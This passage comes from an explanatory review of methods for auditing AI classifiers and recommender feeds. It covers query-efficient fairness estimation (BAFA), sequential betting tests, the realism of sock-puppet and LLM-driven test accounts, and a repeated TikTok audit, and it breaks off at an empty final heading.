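Yan and Zhang's methods become impractical for large language models. Hartmann, Pohlmann and colleagues (2026), in *Audit Me If You Can*, adapted the approach by searching among much smaller models that imitate the one under audit. Their method, BAFA, measures a different kind of gap. A model's AUC is the probability that it scores a random positive example, such as a toxic comment, above a random negative one. BAFA estimates how much the AUC differs between two groups, for example between comments about men and comments about women. It works like this:

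1. The auditor assembles a fixed pool of texts and labels each with the correct answer and the group it concerns.
2. The auditor queries the model on a small starting sample.
3. The software trains two surrogates, small language models that must both reproduce the scores seen so far to within a set tolerance. It trains one to have the largest possible gap and the other the smallest.
4. The two gaps form an interval, and its midpoint is the current estimate.
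5. The software finds the texts in the pool on which the surrogates disagree most, and the auditor queries the model on those.
6. The auditor repeats steps 3 to 5 until the interval is narrow enough or the budget runs out.

Hartmann and colleagues tested BAFA on two pools of about 50,000 texts each. For the first, they built a toxic-comment detector and severely biased it by flipping training labels for comments about marginalised groups, which produced a gap of about 0.14. For the second, GPT-4.1-mini predicted people's occupations from short biographies, with a natural gap of 0.02 to 0.045 between men and women. The table gives the number of queries needed to bring the average error over 20 runs below the target. A stratified sample is a random sample in which each group has the same share as in the pool.

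| Pool | Target error | Stratified sample | Stratified sample plus surrogates | BAFA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Comments | 0.02 | 5,956 | 457 | 144 |
| Comments | 0.05 | 452 | 137 | 80 |
| Biographies | 0.02 | 1,748 | 512 | 340 |
| Biographies | 0.05 | 212 | 210 | 148 |

In the first row, BAFA needs 144 queries and the stratified sample needs 5,956, about 41 times as many. Most of this difference comes from the surrogates. The fourth column uses them with a stratified sample, which the auditor could have drawn in advance, and needs 457 queries. Choosing the texts step by step accounts for the remaining factor of about three. On the biographies at the same target, it reduces the number of queries by about a third.

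The small gains on the biographies at the 0.05 target are unsurprising because the gap is smaller than 0.05. An auditor could have met the target by guessing a gap of zero without sending any queries.

The counts also depend on information that a real auditor lacks. Hartmann and colleagues knew the true gap in each pool, so they could see when the average error had fallen far enough. A low average error is a weaker standard than 95% confidence, so the 144 queries aren't comparable to the thousands that Hoeffding's inequality requires. A real auditor would have to rely on BAFA's interval to decide when to stop. The interval contained the true gap 95% of the time for the comments but only 33% of the time for the biographies, where the surrogates were very different from GPT-4.1-mini. The misses were usually small, about 0.01 on average, but Hartmann and colleagues advise against treating the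 interval as a guarantee when the surrogates differ this much.

BAFA reduces the number of queries, but somebody still has to label the pool, and retraining the surrogates every round takes a lot of computing time. It makes most sense when each query is expensive or the company limits how many an auditor can send.

### When no strategy beats random sampling

*Under manipulations, are some AI models harder to audit?* reaches a much less encouraging result. If a company's family of models can produce any combination of answers, then no way of choosing queries protects against manipulation better than random sampling does. The reason is that the answer about one person says nothing about the next. After any audit, the range of gaps that the company could still switch to is

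2 − (share of group 1 queried + share of group 0 queried).

This formula includes neither the answers nor the choice of people. An auditor who has queried 10% of each group is left with a range of 1.8, out of a maximum of 2, whether they chose those people at random or carefully.

The theorem applies only to families of models that give yes-or-no answers on a finite set of inputs and can fit every possible labelling of that set. It concerns manipulation-proofness and doesn't rule out estimating the gap of the model as it stands. Random sampling can still do this with about 3,500 queries per group, and interactive methods may need fewer.

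A second result relaxes the condition on the model family. It covers models that can fit any answers on a limited number of inputs and still follow a chosen pattern almost everywhere else, as many large models can. The paper concludes that no method beats random sampling here either. But the proof only sets a minimum for the range that remains after an audit. It doesn't show that random sampling reaches that minimum, so interactive methods could still do somewhat better.

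In a toy model that memorises the answers for m of 1,000 inputs and answers no to the rest, the advantage of careful selection shrinks as m grows. With 100 queries, the best possible audit beats random sampling when m is small, but the two are equally good once the model can memorise more than about 70% of the inputs.

The paper also tested four common types of model on three datasets. The most accurate versions were mostly easy to audit because they were simpler than they could have been, so an honest company's model may be easy to audit. But a dishonest company could usually switch to a version that was much harder to audit and lose less than one percentage point of accuracy.

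An auditor of a commercial platform usually knows nothing about the model's family, and so is in the same position as one who faces a family that can show any behavior. BAFA avoids this problem by assuming that the audited model behaves like its surrogates. That assumption made its estimates more efficient in both tests, but the model may still behave quite differently on texts that nobody queried.

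### Stopping as soon as the evidence is strong enough

An auditor can also save queries by fixing the sampling plan and using the results only to decide when to stop. Ordinary significance tests don't allow this because they assume a sample size set in advance. Checking after every batch and stopping at the first significant result raises the risk of a false positive, just as testing many comparisons does.

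Chugg, Cortes-Gomez and colleagues (2023), in *Auditing Fairness by Betting*, describe a test that stays valid however often the auditor looks. The auditor starts with an imaginary $1 and bets that the model is unfair. In each round, they query one random person from each group. Let Y⁰ and Y¹ be 1 if the model approves that person and 0 if it doesn't. The auditor's wealth K changes as follows:

K_t = K_{t−1} · (1 + λ_t · (Y⁰_t − Y¹_t)).

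The auditor sets the stake λ_t before seeing the answers for that round, but can base it on earlier answers. With a stake of 0.5, wealth rises by 50% if the model approves only the person from group 0, falls by 50% if it approves only the person from group 1, and otherwise stays the same. If the model approves both groups at the same rate, no betting strategy makes money on average, and the probability that wealth ever reaches 1/α is at most α. An auditor who reports unfairness only when the starting $1 has grown to $20 therefore has at most a 5% risk of a false alarm, even after checking a thousand times.

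Chugg and colleagues compared the betting test with repeated ordinary tests on credit, census and insurance data. Without a correction, the ordinary tests raised far too many false alarms. With a correction that halved the threshold for each new batch, they usually needed more data than the betting test.

The betting test also works when the auditor chooses whom to sample based on earlier answers, as long as they know each person's chance of selection and weight the answers to compensate. The test remains valid if the company changes its model during the audit, although it may then take longer to detect a gap.

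The number of queries saved by early stopping depends mainly on how far the true gap is from the legal limit. If the law tolerates a gap of ε and the true gap is Δ, the expected number of rounds in the betting test grows roughly with 1/(Δ − ε)². In *Sequential Fairness Auditing with Limited Output Access*, Pitsiorlas, Sourla and Kountouris (2026) found a similar pattern with a different sequential test. They audited models that predict whether someone earns more than $50,000, with a permitted gap of 0.05 between men and women and a budget of 4,000 queries. They ran each audit 20 times.

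| True gap | Average queries | Correct verdicts | Inconclusive |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.17 (two models) | 191 and 215 | 100% | 0% |
| 0.09 (two models) | 2,349 and 2,412 | 75% and 70% | 25% and 30% |
| 0.08 (two models, high earners only) | 2,751 and 2,492 | 20% and 30% | 80% and 70% |

An audit that used the full budget was right at least 95% of the time in every row. This was inevitable in the last row, because the audit queried all 3,362 available high earners. The sequential test never mistakenly cleared any of these models, but its stopping limits lack the kind of exact guarantee that the betting test has.

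Giving the auditor more access to the model can save as many queries as a better stopping rule. When Pitsiorlas and colleagues let the auditor see the model's raw score instead of only a yes-or-no decision, the average number of queries for one of the models with a gap of 0.09 fell from 2,349 to 708. However, that version compares average scores, which isn't quite the same as comparing decisions.

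### Why feeds are different

All the selection methods above assume that one query doesn't change the answer to the next. This is reasonable for a credit model and often for a search engine, but not for a feed. *A Unified Causal Framework for Auditing Recommender Systems for Ethical Concerns* (2024) models each recommendation as depending on the histories of all users, since the system learns from them. A test account's reactions can therefore slightly affect what other people see.

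Suppose an auditor wants to know how many seconds an account must linger on dieting videos before the app starts sending more of them, and expects a cutoff between 1 and 32 seconds. Halving the range each time would take five tests. But if the same account lingers for 16 seconds in the first test and 8 in the second, the first test also affects the second result. The auditor therefore needs a new account for each test, and several more to measure noise. If a test takes a week, the search takes five weeks, and the app may change in the meantime. With a fixed list, the auditor could test 31 durations in one week on separate accounts. Halving uses fewer accounts but takes longer, so two batches may be better here, with the first batch's results narrowing the range for the second.

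The auditor also can't pick the next video from a pool, the way BAFA picks texts. A single reaction can lead to several more inputs. In *Using AI Agents to Automate Black-Box Audits of Personalization Algorithms at Scale*, an account that opened the replies to a tweet had to react to up to five of them before returning to its feed.

Sample-size formulas need adjusting too, because videos in the same feed aren't independent. If an account watches m videos and the correlation between any two of them is ρ, they are worth about

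m / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

independent ones. With 200 videos and a correlation of 0.1, that is fewer than ten. The 3,500 queries per group from Hoeffding's inequality would then require about 370 accounts per group, not 18.

Sequential testing carries over better than query selection, provided the auditor treats each pair of accounts as one round. The auditor opens two matching accounts, randomly gives one a stated age of 15 and the other 30, and bets on which will receive more gambling promotions. If age makes no difference, the bet is fair regardless of what happened to earlier pairs, even if the app has changed between pairs. If the younger account receives more in 80% of pairs, an auditor who starts with $1 and bets half the balance on the younger account each round will reach $20 after fewer than 20 pairs on average.

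## Whether audit data resemble what users see

An auditor can run enough accounts to rule out chance and still measure something that no user experiences. A scripted account will watch 100 political videos in a row, when a person would get bored and stop. Data from real users avoid this problem, but users differ in age, taste and years of past activity, so it is hard to tell why two of their feeds differ.

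*The Diversity Paradox revisited* (2026), a study of feedback loops in recommender systems, describes a similar trade-off. Experiments with real users resemble ordinary use, but platforms restrict them and they tend to be short. Researchers can explore any hypothetical case with simulated users, but the results depend on assumptions about how people behave.

Haroon and colleagues defend trained sock puppets as a compromise. Once an account has watched some videos, YouTube adapts to it much as it would to a person, and the auditor still controls what the account does.

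Control helps identify causes, but that is only part of data quality. For each approach, the table gives rough answers to four separate questions about the data.

| | Scripted accounts | Responsive accounts | Real users |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is the behaviour realistic? | Rarely, because they ignore what the feed offers | More so, but they react too consistently | Yes, unless being observed changes it |
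| Whom do the data cover? | The types of user the auditor built | The types of user the auditor built | People willing to take part |
| Do other inputs contaminate the result? | Auditors can limit this with new accounts and controls | One wrong reaction can affect everything that follows | Years of earlier activity do, and auditors can't remove it |
| Is the recording accurate? | Usually, for the pages the account loads | Usually, but software must also interpret each item | Often only for computers, not phones |

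Hybrid designs combine these strengths and weaknesses. For example, the YouTube bots that copied real viewing histories reflected the tastes of real users, but only those in the Nielsen panel.

### Two settings that auditors usually guess

Auditors have to choose many settings without knowing what is typical. In *Dynamics of Algorithmic Content Amplification on TikTok* (2025), each bot watched about 500 videos a day. The accounts in *The DSA's Blind Spot* used TikTok for an hour a day, because that is roughly the average among TikTok users, and saw about 120 videos.

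Whether such choices matter is hard to test on a live platform, because nobody knows what a perfect audit would find. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti (2024), in *Auditing the audits*, therefore simulated a platform similar to Twitter. They first trained models to predict whether a user will like or retweet a given tweet, using the timelines of 739 volunteers who had installed Horus, the browser extension from the crowdsourced Twitter audit. These records contained 16.7 million displayed tweets, 91,129 likes and 20,724 retweets.

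The researchers then randomly chose 6,363 real accounts from a database of French political Twitter and collected tweets from about two thirds of the accounts each one followed. Each simulated user logged in once a day for 15 days. At every login, the software gathered the tweets from the previous 18 hours and sorted them once with the newest first and once by engagement, which was the sum of the predicted chances of a like and a retweet.

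The researchers could now repeat the audit with different settings. They varied how many accounts each user followed and how many tweets the user scrolled through per session, and measured the median age of the tweets in both feeds.

| Setting | Newest first | Ranked by engagement |
|---|---|---|
| Each user follows 10 to 100 accounts | 2.76 hours | 4.78 hours |
| Users follow realistic numbers of accounts | 47 minutes | 4.52 hours |
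| Sessions of 10 tweets | 25 minutes | 4.5 hours |
| Sessions of 50 tweets | 67 minutes | 4.5 hours |

If a user follows 50 accounts that each post twice a day, about four new tweets arrive every hour, and the newest 30 go back about seven hours. With 500 such accounts, the newest 30 arrive within 45 minutes. The engagement ranking can draw on the full 18 hours in both cases, so the age of the tweets it shows hardly changes.

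An auditor whose accounts follow too few others would therefore find that ranking by engagement makes the tweets 1.7 times as old, when it makes them nearly six times as old for realistic users. In an earlier audit of Twitter, Bartley and colleagues used accounts that followed only 55 to 59 others, although three quarters of Twitter users follow more than 150.

Sessions that are too short have the opposite effect. They exaggerate the difference between the feeds and how much the ranking narrows the range of accounts a user sees. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti measured that range by perplexity, which is the number of equally frequent accounts that would be just as hard to predict. With realistic sessions, perplexity was 30% lower in the engagement feed than in the newest-first feed. The volunteers' median session was 30 tweets, and an audit that recorded only the top ten would have put the difference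 at 40%.

The paper contradicts itself on whether following too few accounts makes the feeds look more or less different in this respect. The correlations it reports imply that the feeds look less different, as they do for age.

### Averages over a mixed audience

The simulation also shows why an audit's choice of users matters. Twitter's researchers had reported that, averaged over all users in a country, its algorithm amplified the mainstream right more than the mainstream left. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti found a similar tilt in their simulation when they averaged over all users. For instance, tweets by far-right members of the French parliament appeared 70% more often in the engagement feed than in the newest-first feed.

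Dividing users by politics changed the result. In the engagement feed, each group generally saw more tweets from politicians who shared its views. Far-left users, for example, saw 42% more tweets from communist members and 31% fewer from the centrist governing party. The simulated ranking favoured tweets that each user was likely to engage with and had no built-in preference for the right.

One exception was that far-left users also saw more tweets from some far-right politicians, sometimes about twice as many. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti attribute this to the two groups' shared hostility to elites, a second political dimension. An auditor who built accounts from a simple left-right scale could easily miss this.

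The result also depended on the measure. In the engagement feed, 10% fewer far-left users saw at least one tweet from members of La France Insoumise, a far-left party, but those tweets appeared 34% more times in total.

Twitter's real algorithm may still treat the right and left differently. The simulation used only likes and retweets, while Twitter used many more signals and also inserted tweets from accounts a user didn't follow. The simulation also produced lower amplification figures, 12% to 108%, compared with more than 100% and up to 153% in the study by Twitter's researchers.

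The simulation's most important limitation is that a user's likes don't affect later feeds. It can therefore test settings such as session length, but it can't show how a platform adapts its feed to an account that behaves unrealistically, which is the bigger worry for audits of feeds.

### Settings that matter on YouTube

On a real platform, an auditor can at least find out which settings change the results. *How Audit Methods Impact Our Understanding of YouTube's Recommendation Systems* (Chandio, Dar and Nithyanand, 2024) tested this with automated browsers. Each browser watched 32 training videos, either popular or obscure, then opened a starting video and followed recommendations for ten steps. The researchers ran both versions of a setting at the same time, compared the recommended videos' popularity, topics and variety of channels, and counted only differences larger than the noise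 baseline.

| Setting | Significant difference? |
|---|---|
| Logged in, or only keeping YouTube's cookies | No |
| Watching all, half, a quarter or a tenth of each video | No |
| Clicking on a video, or loading its address directly | No |
| Keeping or clearing the watch history | Yes, in popularity and topics |
| Popular or obscure training videos | Yes, in popularity and sometimes topics |
| Popular or obscure starting video | Yes, in popularity and topics, and sometimes channels |
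| First or tenth step of recommendations | Yes, in all three |

The first two results would save auditors a lot of money and time, because accounts require phone numbers and some videos last for hours. They also offer some support for Haroon and colleagues' decision to play each training video for only 30 seconds.

But these null results are weak evidence, since most of the comparisons had only four runs on each side. Switching the starting video from popular to obscure changed the average number of views by 1.5 million or 2.9 million beyond chance, depending on the training videos. The 95% confidence interval for the effect of watching half of each video instead of a quarter ran from −3.5 million to 1.5 million views, so an effect as large as the smaller starting-video effect could have gone undetected.

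The starting video affected the popularity of recommended videos more than all 32 training videos together, which changed the average by 0.8 million or 1.8 million views. Chandio and colleagues call this a recency bias. It may be partly because they measured the recommendations shown next to a video, which tend to relate to that video. Hosseinmardi and colleagues found that earlier viewing affects YouTube's homepage recommendations for longer. Even so, an auditor who spends days building a realistic history can spoil the measurement with one unusual video at the end.

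Chandio and colleagues suggest that differences in method help explain why some audits find that YouTube leans left while others find that it pushes people towards radical content. They list watch time as a possible cause, although their own test found no effect from it. Their results suggest that the choice of starting video is a more likely cause.

Accounts with a cleared history received noticeably different recommendations from accounts that kept theirs, so clearing removes at least some of the contamination from earlier videos. This partly supports Hosseinmardi and colleagues' practice of reusing accounts after clearing their history.

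New accounts are also unlike those of most people, who have used a platform for years. *Using AI Agents to Automate Black-Box Audits of Personalization Algorithms at Scale* acknowledges that X may give more or less weight to a stated age when an account has little recorded behaviour. Each account in that audit also used both of X's feeds, so activity in one could have affected the other. The researchers expect that any such effect would make the feeds more alike, in which case the audit underestimated the differences between them.

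### What happens when accounts ignore their own tastes

Many audits follow recommendations without regard for what a user would want to watch. In *The Amplification Paradox in Recommender Systems*, Horta Ribeiro, Veselovsky and West (2023) built a model to show how much this can matter. They wanted to explain why bots that follow recommendations reach more extreme videos, even though the browsing records of real people suggest that recommendations aren't the main route to such videos.

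The model has 600 users and 600 items, divided into five topics from far left to far right. Each user i gets a fixed value, or utility, m_ij from item j. The extreme topics appeal strongly to a few users and hardly at all to everyone else. For each user, the recommender finds the ten users with the most similar histories and offers 20 items based on what those ten consumed.

To decide whether the recommender amplifies a topic q, the researchers first calculate what share of that topic the user would pick from the whole catalogue:

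r_iq = (sum of m_ij over items in q) / (sum of m_ij over all items).

If this share is 25% for left-wing items, the recommender has amplified them if they make up 50% of what the user ends up consuming, and reduced their share if they make up 10%.

In the first simulation, users picked recommended items at random, as many bots do. For users who started with one far-right item, the far-right share of recommendations rose from about 13% to 17% over 20 steps. In the second simulation, users picked items in proportion to their utility. On average, these users consumed fewer extreme items than they would have chosen from the whole catalogue.

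Both simulations used the same algorithm, so a bot audit and a study of real users can produce different results even when both are done correctly. The bots show what the recommender offers to someone with no preferences. Horta Ribeiro and colleagues conclude that audits of this kind provide little information about how common radicalisation is unless they model how users choose.

They compare their model to an existence proof because it shows only that a simple explanation is possible. They tried one set of parameters. More importantly, the users in the model have tastes that never change, so the model can't rule out that real users develop an interest in extreme content, which is what critics of YouTube worry about most.

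Responsive accounts partly address this critique because they choose according to an interest, but accounts like those used by Pecher and colleagues focus much more narrowly on one interest than the users in the model do.

### Who volunteers and what their records miss

Real users bring their own tastes, but an audit can include only those who agree to take part. *Participant-Mediated Collection of Sensitive Digital Trace Data* (2026) cites a 2024 study in which about 80% of people said they would donate data from a platform, but only about a third of those, or roughly 27% of everyone asked, succeeded. People who trusted researchers were more willing to donate and more likely to finish.

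Selection of this kind biases an average by

(1 − share who take part) × (average among participants − average among everyone else).

Suppose toxic posts make up 10% of participants' feeds and 20% of everyone else's. If 27% take part, the audit would measure 10% when the true figure is about 17%. Recruiting ten times as many people in the same way wouldn't correct this error. An auditor can weight the results by age or gender to match the population, but can't easily correct for trust, since nobody knows what distrustful people's feeds contain.

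The records people choose to share can also be unrepresentative. In *Donate or Create?* (2025), researchers asked some participants for their real social media posts and others to create new ones. Far more people declined when asked for real posts, often because of privacy concerns. Participants asked for posts about joy finished more often than those asked for posts about other emotions, partly because the others couldn't find suitable posts. An auditor who asks people for examples of what they saw may get a similarly skewed sample.

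The records people do share have gaps. A browser extension can't record what someone does in a phone app. The session lengths that Bouchaud and Ramaciotti treated as realistic come from desktop computers, so the median of 30 tweets may not apply to phones, where people might scroll for longer or in shorter bursts. An extension also records what a page displays whether or not the person reads it.

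Auditors who fill gaps with data from the platform itself may find those data unreliable. *Forgetful by Design?* (2025) tested YouTube's search function for researchers by running eleven queries weekly for six months, and found major problems with completeness and consistency. If a baseline of available videos omits many on one topic, the platform will appear to amplify that topic even if it doesn't.

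People may also behave differently when they know that an extension is recording them, for example by skipping videos they would be embarrassed to share. It is unclear how much this affects audits. Researchers could compare the extension's records with a download of the same person's data from before they heard of the study, but this check would be imperfect because people can delete parts of their history before they donate it.

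### How well language models imitate clicks

Using a language model to run the accounts requires no volunteers, but it makes the data more realistic only if the model reacts roughly as people do. Researchers have tested this mostly on shopping sites, search engines and web design, where they can compare a model's choices directly with human ones.

Kuric, Demcak and Krajcovic (2026), in *What Would GPT Click*, used 12 design tests in which 3,431 people had shown where they would click first to complete a task, such as activating a membership. They gave GPT-4.1 the same images and tasks, a description of the participants and a list of elements to choose from. GPT-4.1's most common choice matched people's in 71% of tasks. But the distribution of clicks differed significantly in 53% of tasks, mainly because the model put most of its clicks on a single element. On average, people chose nine different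 elements per task and the model chose about five.

More detailed personas, more randomness and the newer GPT-5.2 added little variety. All three researchers work for UXtweak, a company whose platform tests designs on real people, so they have an interest in this result. Even so, the lack of variety is a problem for audits, because accounts that always make the most obvious choice will rarely encounter a harm that mostly affects people who misread a label or click on something odd.

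The persona audit on X set GPT-4o's temperature, which controls how random its answers are, to zero. This may have reduced variety further, because all 20 accounts with the same persona and profile would react in nearly the same way to the same tweet. That makes comparisons between groups more precise, but 20 real people who fit the persona would disagree more often.

Predicting a particular person's next action is harder. *Can LLM Agents Simulate Multi-Turn Human Behavior?* (Lu, Huang and colleagues, 2025) used 31,865 Amazon shopping sessions. Given everything a shopper had seen and done, the best model without special training predicted the exact next action 11.9% of the time. A small model trained on other shoppers' sessions reached 17.3%. These scores understate how plausible the models' behaviour is, because a page may offer dozens of reasonable clicks and even another person would often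 guess wrong. The models are also older than those available now.

Search results offer fewer choices. *UXSim* (2026) showed models the same results pages that real users had seen and scored how closely the models' clicks matched the users' clicks. On a scale from 0 to 1, GPT-4o scored 0.465, almost the same as a conventional statistical model of clicks (0.464). A more elaborate agent scored 0.521.

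Results from other comparisons are mixed. *LLM Agent Meets Agentic AI* (2025) paired each real shopper with a model imitating that person, and found that the models resembled the shoppers meaningfully but differed in important ways. *Are LLMs Good Financial User Simulators?* (2026) found that models roughly matched how inclined investors were to trade, but that this kind of broad agreement can greatly overstate how well a model imitates any one person. This matters for feeds because a platform responds to each account's own sequence of actions. A group of 20 accounts could like a realistic share of political posts overall, yet each could receive a feed that no real user would have.

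Even matching the overall share of tweets that users respond to takes some effort. In the Horus data, volunteers liked about one in 180 displayed tweets and retweeted one in 800. The prompt for the persona audit on X asked for an active response to at least one tweet in five, about 30 times the volunteers' combined rate. The comparison is rough because following an author and reading replies also counted as active responses. *EASE Configuration Facilitates A Reproducible Science of LLM Social Simulations* (2026), a paper about simulated social networks, instead uses prompts that remind the model that people take very few actions.

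An audit account that likes far more videos than real users do can distort the results, because its feed may be more personalised than theirs. *AutoLike* describes research on data donated by 347 TikTok users, which found that 30% to 50% of the videos they received were personalised, and that liking videos and following accounts had the greatest influence.

Auditors can check whether simulated accounts behave like real users before drawing conclusions about what real users see. *On Evaluating User Simulators for Interactive Agents* (2026) calculates the same statistics for simulated and real users and takes their ratio. For a feed, these could include likes per 100 posts, the share of each video watched and session length, all of which donated data can provide. An auditor could also run some accounts at the typical human rate of liking and others at five times that rate. If older profiles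 get more toxic posts at both rates, the finding probably doesn't depend on how often the accounts like posts.

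## Whether audits can be repeated

In the weakest sense, an audit is repeatable if someone else can run the same procedure. A stronger sense requires that they get the same result, and a still stronger one that the conclusion holds in a later year or another country. An audit can be repeatable in one sense but not another. The AdFisher researchers reran their own program two months later and didn't get the same result for job advertisements. When Lurie and Mulligan repeated their searches after a week, many of the top results had changed, but the share of misleading ones was the same.

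Fixing the inputs mainly helps auditors repeat the same procedure. An auditor can pass on a list of searches or videos but can't control how the platform responds to them. On a fast-changing platform, the list itself may soon become unusable.

### A TikTok audit three years later

In *Revisiting Algorithmic Audits of TikTok*, Mosnar, Skurla and colleagues tried to repeat earlier work on what shapes a TikTok feed. They mainly followed Boeker and Urman's *An Empirical Investigation of Personalization Factors on TikTok* (2022), an audit run with automated accounts in the summer of 2021. They also drew on *TikTok and the Art of Personalization* (2024), which analysed real users' data.

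The new audit ran in January and February 2025 and had 17 scenarios. In each one, a test account and a control account used TikTok's website at the same time. They went through 250 videos per session, in four sessions about a day apart, which makes 1,000 videos per account. The test account differed from the control in one respect:

- it appeared to be in Germany, France, Romania or Ukraine instead of the United States;
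- it watched some videos for longer;
- it liked some videos;
- it followed five or ten random creators per session.

The accounts chose which videos to like or watch longer either at random or by matching hashtags to a list of interests. They could also like videos by popular creators. One scenario used two identical accounts to measure noise.

The work took about nine person-months over five months. Some of the difficulty came from the earlier studies. Boeker and Urman had published their code, but Mosnar and colleagues had to reconstruct missing parts, such as the structure of the database. The link to the other study's code didn't work. Some descriptions left out important settings, including how long an account should watch a video, and sometimes the code and the paper disagreed.

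The earlier work also had a mistake in some scenarios: accounts watched the videos they were meant to be interested in for less time than the rest, which gives TikTok the wrong signal. Mosnar and colleagues corrected this, which makes their audit better but a less exact repetition, because a different result could come from the correction.

Other parts were out of date. One of the 2021 interest lists included the football tournament Euro 2020 and the video game GTA 5. The 2025 list had no tournament and replaced GTA 5 with GTA 6. TikTok's feed now contained many more livestreams (about one item in 20) and advertisements (about one in four), which the software had to handle. The software finds videos and buttons using the structure of TikTok's web pages, which changed several times during the audit and varied between countries.

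Sometimes the feature under study disappears. Solarova and colleagues mention an audit of the explanations that TikTok gave for its recommendations. By the time they wrote their paper, the explanations were gone.

### Bans and missing likes

TikTok banned five accounts towards the end of the 2025 audit and 15 more after it finished, nearly half of the approximately 42 accounts implied by the list of scenarios. In Italy, bans came so quickly that the researchers couldn't run the audit at all. They had used proxy servers to make each account appear to be in a particular country, and they suspect these servers led to the bans because some were actually located elsewhere.

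Bans can interrupt an audit and distort its results. TikTok flagged the German test account as suspicious, so it never completed its four sessions. It was also the only foreign account whose feed resembled the American ones, and the researchers think the missing sessions may be why.

A platform can also leave an account open but ignore some of its actions. To check for this, Mosnar and colleagues used European data protection law to request TikTok's records of their automated accounts. The watch histories matched their own logs almost exactly, but most accounts' records contained no likes or follows. These were also missing for non-automated accounts used only through the website, whereas likes and follows made in the phone app did appear. TikTok therefore probably wasn't singling out the bots, but its algorithm may not have used their likes and follows.

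In a later study of polarising topics, Pecher and colleagues, from the same research institute, also used TikTok's website. None of their 68 accounts was banned, but if TikTok still wasn't recording likes made on the website, the recommendations may have depended mostly on watch time. An auditor can check whether likes are recorded by requesting the records of a few trial accounts beforehand. Using the phone app should avoid the problem, though it makes automation harder. *When 'For You' Isn't For You* (2026) presents a method for auditing the app.

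### What had changed since 2021

Boeker and Urman found that following a creator affected the feed more than watching or liking did. In the 2025 audit, watching had the strongest effect and following came second. Liking personalised the feed only when the account chose videos by interest.

TikTok may have changed its algorithm, but the missing records suggest that it may have ignored follows made on its website. If so, the audit couldn't measure how much following matters. The audit also tested following with only two pairs of accounts.

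Some earlier conclusions held up. Location still had a strong effect, and about 36% of the videos matched an account's listed interests. That is within the 30% to 50% that the study of real users classified as personalised, although the two studies calculated this differently. The researchers also repeated four of their own scenarios with new accounts soon afterwards and found no significant differences, but with two pairs per scenario they could have detected only a large one.

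Mosnar and colleagues conclude that TikTok's recommendations have become much more diverse, but their most striking evidence compares two different measures of how similar the feeds of identical accounts were. The 2021 figure, 35%, is the overlap in the posts that both accounts received. The 2025 figure, 10%, comes from comparing the hashtags of each video in one feed with those of each video in the other, then averaging over all the pairs.

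Suppose two accounts receive the same ten videos, on ten unrelated subjects. The 2021 measure gives 100% overlap. The 2025 measure compares hashtags across all 100 pairs of videos, and only the ten pairs that match a video with itself have any in common, so it gives 10%. In the real audit, even videos within a single account's feed scored only about 20%. These figures therefore don't establish that TikTok's recommendations have become more varied, though they may well have.

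### How the measure changes the answer

Different measures also produced conflicting results within the 2025 data. One measure was video popularity, based on the theory that a feed moves from widely viewed videos to more specialised ones as it adapts to the user. The table shows how much average views fell between the first 125 videos and the last 125.

| What the test account did | Test accounts | Control accounts |
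|---|---|---|
| Liked or followed at random | −67% | −18% |
| Watched random videos longer | −2% | −38% |
| Liked by interest or creator | −64% | −66% |
| Watched longer by interest | −70% | −64% |

By this measure, random likes and follows had a large effect. Watching random videos for longer seemed to make the feed less personalised, and choosing by interest made little difference compared with the controls.

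The ranking that puts watching first is based on how similar the hashtags were in test and control feeds. Similarity fell by 2.1 percentage points when accounts watched random videos longer and by 1.4 points when they chose the videos by interest, which are small changes to base a ranking on. Liking overtook watching after about 1,000 videos when measured by the share of videos that carried one of the chosen hashtags. That result is hard to explain if TikTok wasn't counting the likes. The timing is also hard to explain, because each account was supposed to watch only 1,000 videos.

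The results also depend on how strictly the auditor defines a match. If one video is tagged "cat" and "funny" and another "cutecat" and "home", they have no hashtags in common on a strict measure. The researchers' more lenient measure counts them as fully similar because "cutecat" contains "cat". In the location tests, control accounts in the United States had a strict similarity of 25% to 38%, about ten times as high as most comparisons involving accounts abroad. On the lenient measure, similarity was 80% to 90% for the control accounts and about 65% for those comparisons.

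The unit of analysis can matter just as much. *Auditing Differential Visibility of Political Content on TikTok* (2026) argues that the choice between counting videos and counting accounts can by itself create or remove a finding. It criticises an earlier comparison of 318 videos for treating each one as independent, even when several came from the same account.

An auditor who chooses a measure in advance can't later pick whichever measure gives the most dramatic result. But a later auditor may need a different measure, and can recalculate the old result only if the first team saved the videos' details. Otherwise nobody can compare the two audits' results directly, as with the 35% and the 10%.

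### Scripts that stop working and rules that drift

Suppose an auditor in 2023 wrote a script in which an account watches 50 particular dieting videos. If 15 of them have been deleted by 2026, the script can't run as written, and replacing them makes it a slightly different test.

A rule such as "watch any dieting video to the end" would still run, but if the feed offered mostly juice fasts in 2023 and mostly weight-loss drugs in 2026, the account would send TikTok different signals. The auditor might not notice, because the software would not fail. The TikTok audits that use hashtag lists have both problems, because their accounts respond to whatever appears and the hashtags that define the accounts' interests go out of date.

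Whether to keep the rule or the videos constant depends on the question. To find out whether TikTok still sends harmful videos to people interested in dieting, the auditor should keep the rule, since those people would also be watching current videos. To find out whether TikTok still responds the same way to the same viewing, the auditor needs the original videos, or as many as are left.

### What auditors need to publish

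Both kinds of audit need to publish their code, account settings, dates and measures. The rest depends on how the accounts chose their actions.

| | Fixed inputs | Responsive inputs |
|---|---|---|
| Instructions | The full script and the list of queries or videos, in order | The behaviour rule, with the full text of any prompts |
| Random choices | The seeds | The seeds and the model's randomness settings |
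| Decision-making software | Usually none | The exact version of each language model or classifier |
| Record of the run | Everything the platform returned | The full trajectory of each account, with times |
| Reasons for actions | The script | A log of the software's output for each item |

A seed is a number that makes a program repeat the same random choices. Mosnar and colleagues' software chose 25 of every 250 videos at random to watch for longer. With the same seed, another auditor could choose the same 25 positions in the feed, but TikTok would probably show different videos there.

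The prompt alone can be misleading to someone trying to repeat a responsive audit. *Using AI Agents to Automate Black-Box Audits of Personalization Algorithms at Scale* prints its prompts, which ask for an active response to at least one tweet in five. In the log of 243,259 decisions, the accounts responded actively to 63% of tweets, mostly by opening the replies. They liked about 6% and followed only 13 authors in total. Anyone working only from the prompt might expect the accounts to be much more passive than they were.

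Records of the run also show how far it departed from the plan. The same audit is described as having 1,120 accounts, but many failed X's verification at sign-up and only 826 went into use. That is an average of about 15 accounts for each combination of persona and profile, compared with the planned 20. Half the accounts were active for 12 days or fewer of the 24-day experiment.

If an auditor publishes everything at once, a platform could use the script or prompts to recognise the next round of accounts. An auditor who plans to repeat the study can withhold those parts until the last round is over.

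### When the language model is withdrawn

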